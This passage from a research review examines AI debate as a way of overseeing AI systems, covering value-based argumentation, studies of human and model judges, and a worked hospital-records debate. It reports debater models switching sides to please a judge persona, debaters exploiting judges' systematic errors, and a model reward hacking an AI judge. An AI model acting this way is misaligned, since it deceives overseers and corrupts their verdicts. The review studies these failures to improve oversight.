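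The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, and instruction training improved the match modestly. Some of the mismatch must come from the method, because choosing between two bundles of values is a different task from ordering arguments. The method can't explain all of it, because the rankings also changed with the number of arguments. Rankings from 5 arguments matched those from 10 or 20 less well than the rankings from 10 and 20 matched each other. The rankings were also less consistent for 63 survey questions on public issues such as crime and automation than for everyday dilemmas, and policy debates are more like the survey questions. The models were small even when Nair and Wang tested them, so the results may exaggerate the problem for current models.

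Chen and colleagues tested three larger models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. Each model chose between two options in each dilemma. The researchers sorted the values behind the options into four groups that roughly match Schwartz's: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. For each pair of groups, they counted how often a model chose the option from one group over the option from the other, then averaged the results to get an overall winning rate for each group.

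Benevolence and connection had the lowest winning rate in all three models, and exploration and growth won significantly more often than security and stability. Security did better, and growth worse, in the women's advice forum than in the careers forum.

When the researchers reversed the order of the two options, about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same. The rest depended on the order, which has nothing to do with values.

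A winning rate also isn't a ranking in Bench-Capon's sense, because a ranking settles every conflict between the same two values the same way. In Chen and colleagues' data, the difference between GPT-4o's winning rates for growth and security had a p-value of 0.018. A model that always put growth above security would have shown a much clearer difference over so many dilemmas, so GPT-4o probably tended to favour growth without having a fixed ranking.

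Zhang and colleagues tested the widest range of changes. They wrote 36 scenarios from 12 pairs of opposing values and turned them into 1,440 questions for ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-4o scored from 1 to 6 how closely each answer resembled that of someone who holds a given value. Its scores correlated with people's scores (0.75) about as well as people's scores correlated with each other (0.76).

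Published rankings for two of the models were similar but not identical. With no special instructions, GPT-5.2 ranked security first, followed by universalism, benevolence and self-direction. Qwen3-Max ranked universalism first, followed by benevolence, security and self-direction. Both put power and hedonism in the last two places.

Such a ranking goes beyond what the questions tested, because they covered only 12 of the 45 pairs that ten values form. No question set security against universalism, for example, so their relative positions come from comparing scores on different questions. The choice of pairs may be why benevolence did so well here and so badly in Chen and colleagues' study. Zhang and colleagues set it only against power and achievement, whereas on Reddit it often meant staying loyal to a friend or partner at some risk to one's own safety. The models and methods also differed,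 so the comparison is only suggestive.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether priorities change between general statements and concrete cases. They gave each model a standard questionnaire with 40 short portraits of people, asked how similar its principles were to each person's, and compared the results with its answers to the conflicts. They also compared its answers to ordinary conflicts with its answers under pressure, where the researchers told the model that any delay would cause total failure and it had to choose one value at the expense of the other.

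| Change | Values that rose (number of models out of 10) | Values that fell |
|---|---|---|
| From questionnaire to concrete conflict | benevolence (10), tradition (10), self-direction (8) | power (9), conformity (9), universalism (8) |
| From ordinary conflict to emergency | security (10), achievement (9), conformity (8) | hedonism (10), tradition (9), stimulation (9) |

Most of the average changes were between a third of a point and one point. Qwen3-Max's pattern under pressure was similar for three wordings of the emergency.

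The models may not have reordered their values under pressure. An emergency increases what is at stake for safety, and a person with steady priorities might give up more pleasure to avoid a disaster than to avoid a small risk. Bench-Capon's model can't represent this, because its ranking of values leaves out how much of each value is at stake. A change in the answers could therefore come from a change in the language model's priorities or in the facts in the prompt.

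Personas had a larger effect. In one example, a government proposes total surveillance of data to prevent terrorism, and the model has to advise as a security official or as a civil-rights activist. Zhang and colleagues expected each value to score highest when the persona supported it, lower with no persona, and lowest when the persona opposed it. This held in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. The gap between the supporting and opposing personas averaged 2.46 points and ranged from 1.58 for security to 3.20 for power.

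This is weak evidence of instability, since the models were following the prompt. It also suggests that a model could stand in for a chosen audience. In another test, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were instructed to act as someone whose whole worldview followed a single supreme principle. The chosen value came first all 20 times, even when it was power or hedonism.

An audience in a VAF has to rank all the values, but this test covered only the top one. A model given such an instruction might also bend the facts to suit its principle, and Bench-Capon's rule that facts rank first is meant to prevent this. A prompt for a judge would therefore need to state the complete ranking and tell the model not to let it affect factual questions.

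The effect of framing depended on the value. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to assess either the claim that prioritising a value is essential for progress or the claim that it causes harm. GPT-4o then scored how favourable each answer was to the value, from −2 to 2. When the prompt presented the claim of harm, all ten models gave negative assessments of stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition. None did so for universalism or self-direction, whose scores averaged 0.79 and 0.57. Five models were negative about security, and five about benevolence. A debater who attacks the value behind an opponent's argument might therefore succeed with some values and not others. But each prompt asked about only one value, so the results don't show whether criticism would change how a model ranks two values against each other.

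### Working out the verdict

Once the graph, the labels and the ranking are fixed, a short program can compute the verdict. The harder task is reading a transcript and working out which arguments attack which.

Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether language models can reach the verdicts of a formal method from the text alone. The method, QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate), gives each argument a degree of acceptability instead of accepting or rejecting it. Every argument started with the same weight, 0.5. Attacking arguments lower an argument's score and supporting arguments raise it, and stronger ones have more effect. If A attacks B and B attacks C, A keeps its 0.5, B loses the most, and C loses less because A has weakened its attacker. Dung's framework would accept A and C equally.

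The debates came from the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, whose three acts contain 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and from 19 debates on the website Debatepedia, which averaged 13 arguments each. The models received a numbered list of arguments in their original order and ranked them by strength. Sanayei and colleagues compared these rankings with QuAD's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives averages for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B.

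| Instructions to the model | Debatepedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Three examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Three examples with step-by-step reasoning | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Even with the best instructions, agreement was moderate, and the best result on Debatepedia was a correlation of 0.54, for GPT-4o. The models did worse on longer debates. When the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing the relations between them, Llama 3 70B's correlation with the best instructions also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34 on Debatepedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model had apparently relied on the order of the conversation to work out which argument answered which, as people probably would too.

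Larger versions of Llama did better than smaller ones. But DeepSeek R1, a large model trained to reason step by step, only matched the others on the play and did worse than all four on Debatepedia, partly because its answers often didn't follow the required format. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

A model that followed its instructions would sometimes have good reason to disagree with QuAD's ranking, because the instructions were to consider logical strength as well as attacks and supports. With equal starting weights, QuAD ignores how convincing an argument is in itself, so a silly argument that nobody answered scores as well as an excellent one.

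The study doesn't involve values. Its arguments have no value labels, and there are no audiences, so an attack has the same effect whoever is judging. It also excludes graphs with cycles, because QuAD's scores may not settle in them. That rules out any pair of arguments that attack each other, such as those for raising and cutting income tax. The results therefore can't show whether a model would apply a ranking of values correctly to such a dispute.

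The results of Sanayei and colleagues help to show how well a model can draw the graph of attacks and supports. They asked models to list these relations and counted one as correct only if the model got both arguments and the type right. On Debatepedia, F1 was 0.31 with step-by-step instructions alone and 0.71 after three worked examples. On the play, the best average F1 was 0.59. On its shortest act, with one worked example, F1 reached 0.71. The models found 77% of the true relations in that act, but about a third of the relations they listed were wrong.

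One missing attack can change a verdict. Among Bench-Capon's first four arguments, C is that Hal can make up for taking the insulin by paying, and it attacks B, the argument that taking it was wrong. If a model misses this attack, nothing defeats B for people who put property first, and B then defeats the argument that Hal was justified. People who put life first still accept that he was justified, so the two audiences disagree about an argument that both should accept. That graph has only three attacks, yet a model that found each one 77% of the time, with independent errors, would find all three about 46% of the time.

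## Experiments on AI debates with judges who start from different beliefs

In most experiments on AI debate, a person or a language model reads the transcript and names a winner without drawing a graph of the arguments. What this judge already believes can matter as much as the arguments. In three studies, researchers recorded or set beliefs before the debate began, the judges' in two and the debaters' in one.

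### COVID-19 claims before two kinds of judge

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those beliefs. The judges assessed whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experts had checked each of the 121 claims against journal articles.

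Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources then argued for and against the claim over three rounds, and the judge could question either copy. In the comparison condition, known as consultancy, a single copy of GPT-4o argued for an assigned side, which was wrong about half the time. Afterwards the judge answered again. Each condition had 448 sessions.

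| Judges | Debate, first and final accuracy | Consultancy, first and final accuracy | Gap between final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The study's abstract reports a benefit from debate of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical ones. Those figures are the gaps in the last column, which compare debate with consultancy. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate compared with their own first answers. Mainstream judges seem to benefit more only because consultancy made their answers worse. The gap for sceptical judges isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2), although one caption in the paper gives p < 0.01 for it.

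The harm came mostly from sessions in which the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. After these sessions, only 39.5% of mainstream judges' answers were still right, compared with 60.9% of sceptical judges' answers. Sceptical judges were nearly as willing as mainstream judges to accept a correction when the consultant was right (72% compared with 78%), so they weren't simply ignoring the consultant.

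Debate tends to look good in experiments where the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, according to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a report on debates about code and logic. People who ask a chatbot for advice usually get the answer it considers best, which should be right more than half the time. The gain of 7 points is therefore a better guide than the gap of 10 or 15. Even that gain may overstate what debate adds, because there was no comparison group of judges who only read the reference sources.

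The two groups' beliefs also made little difference to their first answers, which were right 64.2% and 62.0% of the time in the debate condition. Someone who believes masks work can still misjudge a specific claim about cloth masks. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate evens out differences that appear between the groups under consultancy, but their test of this was not significant (p = 0.13).

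Judges' initial confidence mattered more. When judges started with a wrong answer and little confidence in it, debate corrected 61.5% of their answers. When they were confident in their wrong answer, debate corrected 33.3%, slightly fewer than consultancy did, though the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

Judges also estimated their own chances of being right more accurately after debates than after consultancy. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability of being right and the result, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so even after debates the judges did only slightly better than that.

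### Models that imitate the judges

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that copied the human judges' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With these personas, the model judged 78.5% of claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The small model Qwen2.5-7B, also without a persona, got 70.7%. They see this as a sign that models with personas could help supervise advanced AI systems.

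The personas didn't make the model judge more like the people it was imitating, though. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on the same claim 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Accuracy alone would produce about 61% agreement with the persona, for two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time and whose errors are unrelated, and 58% without it. So the persona raised accuracy, for reasons the study doesn't settle, but the model's answers matched those of the individual people less closely. This is a reason for caution about using simulated audiences as judges, since a prompt can describe a person's outlook without reproducing that person's verdicts.

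### Debaters who know who is judging

The 78.5% came from debates in which the debaters also knew the judge's persona. When they didn't, the figure was 77.3%, so knowing it made little difference on factual claims. Debaters adapt to the judge much more on subjective questions.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. The researchers asked GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their own answers, posing each question five times and again in different words. They dropped any question that one or more models answered inconsistently, which left 145. They then described a judge to a model and asked which side it wanted to defend, having written the judge's persona to clash with the model's own answer. For example, when one model had put duty above retribution, the researchers told it that the judge was a vindictive person who favored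 vigilante justice.

All four models changed sides far more often when they had read such a persona. The researchers call this sycophancy, but the models were also following the prompt, which gave them the goal of convincing the judge. A human advocate free to choose sides might do the same. In training, though, this behavior could remove the disagreement that debate depends on. The original proposal lets both systems give the same answer, and two systems that know the judge's preferences may well do so. This couldn't happen in the experiment, because the second debater always got the opposite side.

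Only the debaters read the persona. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and played no character, so the study doesn't show whether tailoring arguments to the judge wins debates.

The researchers also measured each model's persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against each other. GPT-o3, the strongest debater, rated about 98 points above Claude Sonnet 4, which corresponds to winning about 64% of their debates. Every model had a higher rating when it defended its own earlier answer than when it argued against it. The researchers read this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

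Another explanation is that the judge may already have shared the debaters' views. When debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge considered each question 24 times, with different debaters on each side, and on average chose the same side 84.5% of the time. Many of the questions were one-sided, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe, or whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. The four debaters and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably agree about bribes, so a model that argues against taking one is probably defending the judge's view as well as its own. Separating the two effects would require questions on which the judge disagrees with the debater, but the researchers did not measure the judge's own answers. They suggest doing so in future work.

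The same explanation would fit a result that the researchers find paradoxical. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of single arguments that one model had written for opposite sides of a question. It tended to rate the arguments against the writing model's own view as clearer and more relevant, and it found more evidence in them. A debater may have to work harder when arguing for the unpopular side, and may lose even then.

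The models also seemed to rank principles consistently, as a value-based framework requires, but some of that consistency comes from the method. All four models put the law first whenever keeping it conflicted with keeping a promise. However, the researchers had already thrown out 155 questions on which some model wavered, and they grouped the remaining ones by the principle the models had followed.

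When the debaters took turns, the judge gave the second speaker a significant advantage in five of the six pairings of models, a habit unrelated to anyone's values.

### Judges who know little about the topic

People know a lot about COVID-19 and have strong opinions about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues, who also wrote *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested the opposite case in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten subjects that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules.

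The 507 human judges were sorted by a general belief about the subject, so that about half started with a true belief and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s amounted to exploratory research. In fact, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights during that period. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person judged only one debate, so that earlier debates could not affect their judgment.

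| Procedure | Before | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| One judge, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Judges who discuss the debate | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person discussing with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
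| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Only the single judge's gain from debate and the two voting gains (p = 0.028 each) are significant after correction for the number of tests.

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is the study's main result, but it probably exaggerates the effect. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. The group also started unusually low, since every other group of individual judges started at 50% or a little above. People who guess tend to be right half the time, so a group of guessers that happens to start at 41% will tend to move towards 50% when it answers again, even if it learns nothing. Across the three groups that answered the same question again after reading a debate, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%. This rise of about 11 points is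 a fairer estimate, and it is not far from Rahman and colleagues' 7 points.

Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carries over to related questions, because judges who answered a different question about the same subject did about as well after the debate as judges who answered the debated question. But the interval around the difference between the groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data are consistent with either full transfer of the benefit or a large loss.

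Language models gained less. Without any assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068) and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the answers already, so they had little to learn from a debate. The pattern fits a result from code and logic tasks in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), where debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

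Carro and colleagues also used prompts to give the models a true or a false general belief. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91.4% of the time with a true belief and 13.1% with a false one. Afterwards it was right 93.4% and 8.1% of the time, so each version moved slightly further towards its assigned belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with a false belief, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told the models to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its answer may therefore be unpersuaded, or it may just be following the first instruction. Either way, an AI judge with an assigned outlook is a poor test of whether a debate would change the mind of a person who holds that outlook.

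### Panels of judges

Voting produced the largest gains for people. Carro and colleagues used the answers already given by single judges and discussion groups to calculate what each group would have decided by vote. In the weighted version, the votes of more confident judges count for more.

Most of the extra gain is a statistical effect of combining votes. Under Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, a majority vote magnifies whatever tendency the voters already have. The people whose answers went into the votes were right about 47% of the time before the debate and about 61% afterwards, a rise of 14 points. If their errors were unrelated, majorities of three would be right about 46% of the time before the debate and 66% afterwards, a rise of about 20 points. The simple majority vote gained 19. Voting is therefore an easy way to use whatever the judges have learned, though it didn't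 make the debate more instructive.

Weighting votes by confidence helps if confident judges are right more often, as they were here. After the debate, judges whose confidence was 75 or more were right 74% of the time, against 61% for all judges. In a dispute about values, a voter who is certain that equality matters more than enterprise isn't more likely to be right than one who hesitates, unless there is a correct ranking and people tend to be more certain when they have it right. Otherwise, weighting the votes would only give more say to the people with the strongest feelings.

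Discussion added almost nothing for human judges, and it made copies of one language model less accurate. Carro and colleagues put together panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with a one-judge majority for either the true or the false belief. When panels of three had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority.

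In panels of three that didn't need to agree, minority judges switched answers more often when they held the right answer (25.8%) than when they held the wrong one (17.7%). The difference was not statistically significant after controlling for the judges' confidence. In panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and the minority judges who switched were more often the mistaken ones. Because these panels varied models and personas together, it is unclear which of the two helped. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference by itself.

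If the judges had disagreed about values instead of facts, this pressure to conform could have led a judge who puts property first to give way to two who put life first. She would not have corrected an error by doing so, and a verdict reached by forced consensus would not show that she disagreed.

### Errors that a debater can exploit

A judge's random mistakes do limited harm in training, because over many debates they favour each side about equally. Mistakes that always lean the same way are worse, because a debater can learn to rely on them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue that these systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. They also argue that a diverse jury might reduce the risk, because a false argument that exploits one judge's weakness may fail with another judge who doesn't share it. Carro and colleagues summarise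 this argument and tested parts of it with their panels.

Judges often make one kind of error more than the other. Elasky and colleagues asked models to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, sometimes after a critic had attacked it. In 14 of 20 combinations of models, tasks and procedures, at least 70% of the judge's errors were approvals of wrong answers rather than rejections of right ones. A proposer trained on such verdicts would gain more by making wrong answers look good than by avoiding them.

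*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why such errors matter for debate in particular. The more elaborate versions of debate break a large question into a tree of smaller ones, and people answer only the smallest. If people reliably get a certain kind of small question wrong, a debater can steer the argument towards it, and the mistake then passes up the tree to the main question.

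The jury proposal works only if the judges' weaknesses differ. When most of a panel of identical models held the same false belief, voting kept the error, and adding more copies of the model did not help. Human juries drawn from one town or one profession could share a weakness in the same way. None of the three studies tested a jury against debaters trained to beat it. All the debaters were ordinary models following a prompt, and in the largest study they argued for statements the researchers had assigned. Carro and colleagues accept that their results concern the average case, while Voudouris, Witte and Akata worry about the worst case.

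Some evidence on trained debaters comes from mathematics. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reported that a single model trained to please an AI judge learned to get high rewards without solving the problems correctly, and that training two models to debate before the judge reduced this. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Wells and co-workers, in which debate training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge. In both cases the researchers could detect the exploitation by comparing the judge's verdicts with the problems' known answers.

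A dispute about values has no answer key against which to check a judge's verdict. Suppose a judge favours whichever debater talks about security, and the debaters learn to bring security into everything. They may be exploiting a judge who is easily frightened or giving relevant reasons to one who sincerely ranks security first, and the record of wins and losses would look the same. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, distinguishes these cases, listing biased judgement and "plural and contested values" as separate obstacles to human supervision of AI. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* counts idiosyncratic priors and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error. A judge's unusual ranking of values could easily be classed as either, and a diverse jury would dilute its influence in both cases.

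### What a measure of accuracy leaves out

The COVID-19 study and the study of unfamiliar technology both used questions with right answers, so the researchers could count how many judges moved towards the truth. In a value-based framework, arguments about such questions are labelled fact, which every audience ranks first. People can disagree about masks or supersonic aircraft and still rank values the same way, so they could all belong to one audience. Their disagreement is like the dispute over whether Carla has plenty of insulin, where each audience has two positions until somebody settles the facts.

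The results on that step are modestly encouraging. Debate moved people with mistaken beliefs in the right direction by about the same amount whether or not they were sceptics. But roughly three in ten final answers were still wrong in the COVID-19 study, and roughly four in ten in the other. A framework that took its facts from judges like these would often apply the audience's ranking of values correctly, but to mistaken facts.

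Neither study tests how well a debate handles a conflict of values. Carro and colleagues left such questions out because they often have no objective answer, so nobody can calculate a judge's accuracy. This excludes the politically divided topics on which people have the strongest prior beliefs. One could still measure whether a debate changes people's minds, but that wouldn't show that they were judging better. Carro and colleagues think such questions need different measures, such as bias and fairness, and plan a separate paper on them.

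The moral dilemmas in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* come closer to debates about values, since some of them set one value against another. The paper measured which debater won and how that depended on the debater's own view. It did not vary the judge's ranking of values to see whether the verdict changed, and the judge gave a single verdict without indicating whether someone with other priorities would have decided differently.

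Nobody seems to have published an experiment that used a value-based framework to judge an AI debate. The closest work, by Sanayei and colleagues, compared language models with a formal scoring method, but it involved neither AI debaters nor values.

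## What a verdict for each ranking would offer in an AI debate

Without such an experiment, one can still work through a debate by hand. The debate below is invented. The calculations apply Bench-Capon's definitions to it and are not taken from a published study.

### A debate about hospital records

A hospital is deciding whether to open its patient records to medical researchers. One AI system argues for release and another against it. So far they have made four arguments.

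- p (health): The hospital should release the records, because researchers could use them to find better treatments.
- q (privacy): Someone could identify patients from the records. q attacks p.
- r (privacy): The records will never leave a secure site, where researchers can't see names or addresses. r attacks q.
- s (fairness): Uninsured patients are missing from the records, so the research would neglect people who already get the worst care. s attacks p.

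Three values can be ranked in six ways. Nothing attacks r, so every audience accepts it. Since q and r both serve privacy, r defeats q under every ranking, and q no longer counts against p even for people who put privacy first.

Nothing attacks s either, so every audience accepts it. For audiences that rank fairness above health, s defeats p. At this point, p is accepted under the three rankings that put health above fairness and rejected under the other three.

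The system arguing for release has one turn left. It could make either of these replies, and each attacks s.

- t (fairness): The hospital will add the records of its free clinics, so the research will cover uninsured patients as well.
- u (health): The research would save so many lives that the hospital shouldn't hold it up because of this gap.

| Ranking, highest first | Attack of s on p | Attack of u on s | p after reply t | p after reply u |
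|---|---|---|---|---|
| health, privacy, fairness | fails | succeeds | accepted | accepted |
| health, fairness, privacy | fails | succeeds | accepted | accepted |
| privacy, health, fairness | fails | succeeds | accepted | accepted |
| privacy, fairness, health | succeeds | fails | accepted | rejected |
| fairness, health, privacy | succeeds | fails | accepted | rejected |
| fairness, privacy, health | succeeds | fails | accepted | rejected |

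Reply t serves the same value as s, so it defeats s for every audience. No objection to p then remains, so all six audiences accept p.

Reply u makes no difference to p. The attack of s on p and the attack of u on s compare the same two values in opposite directions, so exactly one of them succeeds under each complete ranking. Reply u therefore defeats s only under rankings where s already fails to defeat p.

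A single judge who puts health first would give the same verdict after either reply, and would have given it even if the system had ignored s, so training on her verdicts would teach the system nothing about which reply is better. Collecting verdicts for all six rankings would show the difference between the replies.

Reply u does help with people who have not ranked health against fairness. For them both attacks succeed, so u defeats s and they accept p, which they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose the system instead appeals to privacy, the third value, and says that uninsured patients asked to be left out because they feared being traced. This argument defeats s unless fairness ranks above privacy, so it wins over people who rank privacy first, fairness second and health last, but not people who rank fairness first. Audiences then accept p under four of the six rankings.

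### Answering an objection in its own value

The example suggests a general rule, which also follows from the definitions. To win every audience, a debater has to answer each objection with an argument that serves the objection's own value or states a fact. Suppose that an objection o attacks p, and that audiences can rank the values in any order as long as fact comes first. The attack succeeds for an audience that ranks o's value above everything except fact, so that audience can accept p only if it also accepts an argument that defeats o. An argument for any other value can't defeat o, because this audience ranks o's value higher.

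Such an answer is enough unless somebody attacks it, in which case the result depends on the value behind the attack. Suppose the opponent argues that a single secure site shuts out researchers from poorer regions, who can't afford to travel there. This fairness argument attacks r. People who rank fairness first, privacy second and health last now reject r, so for them q defeats p. The other five audiences still accept p. If the attack on r had appealed to health instead, p's defender could have ignored it, because it would succeed only for people who rank health above privacy, and for them q doesn't defeat p anyway. This is Bench-Capon's rule that a line of argument stops when a value repeats, and his parity theorem relies on it.

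A factual answer is safe only while nobody disputes it. If the opponent replies that researchers on such sites have recovered patients' names before, the two systems disagree about something that evidence can settle. Ordinary AI debate is designed for such disagreements, so it could settle the facts before anyone applies a ranking.

Giving a verdict for each ranking loses one advantage of the original design. Irving and colleagues keep debates short by following a single line of argument. The debaters don't list every consideration, and a debater who switches to a different argument loses. But different audiences may reject p because of different objections. If nobody had answered either q or s, four rankings would lead to rejection. A debate that followed only q would find three of the four, as would one that followed only s, so finding all four requires debating both objections.

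### One objection too many, and one supporter too few

Acceptance by every audience is easy to prevent. Suppose the system has replied with t and all six audiences accept p. The opponent uses its last turn to object that releasing the records would mean more forms for hospital staff. If the objection promotes a fourth value, convenience, there are now 24 rankings, and 12 of them put convenience above health. Unless someone answers the objection, p is only subjectively accepted, although hardly anyone ranks convenience above health.

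The opponent needs only one unanswered objection, while the defender has to answer them all, so a limit on the number of turns favours whoever speaks last. Banning new objections in the final turn would help, as would leaving out rankings that nobody holds. But somebody would have to decide which rankings to leave out, and that person could exclude a minority's ranking because it is inconvenient.

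Acceptance by some audience has the opposite weakness, because it is very easy to get. An audience that puts health first ignores objections based on any other ordinary value, so it accepts any health argument that survives the objections based on health and on fact. Suppose someone proposes publishing the records, with names, on the open internet because more researchers would then use them. Every privacy objection fails for the health-first audience, so the proposal is subjectively acceptable.

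An objection based on health would work much better. If patients knew that their records would be published, many would stop telling their doctors the truth, and their treatment would suffer. If nobody answers this objection, it defeats the proposal under every ranking. So a debater who wants an argument to fail for every audience should attack it with a fact or with an argument based on the same value.

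### What debaters gain from choosing the labels

Both rules give debaters a reason to choose their labels carefully. The table below shows how many of the six rankings result in p being accepted, depending on the label on s and the kind of argument that answers s. It assumes that nobody attacks the answer.

| Label of s | No answer | Fairness answer | Health answer | Factual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
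| fairness | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| privacy | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| health | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The opponent's best move would be to label s as fact. Uninsured patients are missing from the records. If that fact counted as an objection to releasing the records, t could no longer defeat it, and p, which was accepted under six rankings, would be accepted under none.

The system arguing for release has similar options. It could present u as a fairness argument by adding that most of the patients saved would be uninsured. It could also label r as fact, which would protect r from the complaint about researchers in poorer regions. The label would be plausible, because where the records are kept is a matter of fact.

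Making debaters spell out their arguments gives some protection. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a fixed form: in these circumstances, we should perform this action, to bring about new circumstances, which will realise a goal, which will promote a value. They list seventeen critical questions for challenging such an argument. Some are about facts, such as whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action would have the stated consequences. Others are about values, such as whether the action has a side effect that demotes some other value.

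The side effect in s is that research would neglect the uninsured, so the label for s should be fairness. Its factual part, that these patients are missing from the records, can be challenged separately. Another of the questions is whether the goal promotes the stated value. If a debater says u serves fairness, the opponent can ask for evidence that the uninsured would benefit most. A sensible rule for judging debates would allow the label "fact" only for replies to the factual questions.

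This doesn't settle how finely to divide the values. Suppose the opponent persuades the judge that t serves accuracy rather than fairness, since it is about making the records complete. Then t defeats s only for people who rank accuracy above fairness. With four values there are 24 rankings, and audiences accept p under 16 of them instead of all. Debaters gain from merging values when they attack an argument and from dividing them when they defend one. If all the arguments served one broad value such as welfare, every attack would succeed and p would win with either reply. The list of values therefore has to be fixed before the debate.

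Debaters may also change labels unintentionally. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tracked the values that language models appealed to while debating moral judgments. When two models agreed, they shared about three of the five values each had invoked, and reaching consensus was strongly linked to coming to appeal to the same values. If the same thing happened in the hospital debate, the model arguing for release might gradually start describing its health arguments in terms of fairness. Recording the label when a debater first makes an argument would at least show the change. Language models mislabel arguments too often to settle such disputes on their own.

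Game theorists ask whether some rule would make honesty a debater's best strategy. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, by Rahwan and Larson, works out when one way of evaluating arguments does this. Earlier results covered only people who hide arguments, and this paper also covers people who lie. But it uses Dung's framework, where arguments have no value labels that a debater could misstate.

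### Three ways to turn the verdicts into a reward

To train AI systems on such debates, somebody has to turn the six verdicts into a reward. Irving and colleagues suggest that a judge could give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score, which keeps the debate zero-sum.

If both systems in a debate received a reward for behaving honestly, they could agree on statements that sound consistent but are false. Rewarding both for reaching a conclusion that every audience accepts would have a similar flaw, because every audience accepts an argument that nobody attacks. The systems would learn not to raise objections.

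The table applies three rules to the hospital debate and shows the score for the system that argues for release.

| Rule | s unanswered | Reply u (health) | Reply t (fairness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if every ranking accepts p, −1 if none does, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One stated ranking: health, privacy, fairness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One stated ranking: fairness, privacy, health | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rankings weighted by how many people hold them | −0.05 | −0.05 | 1 |

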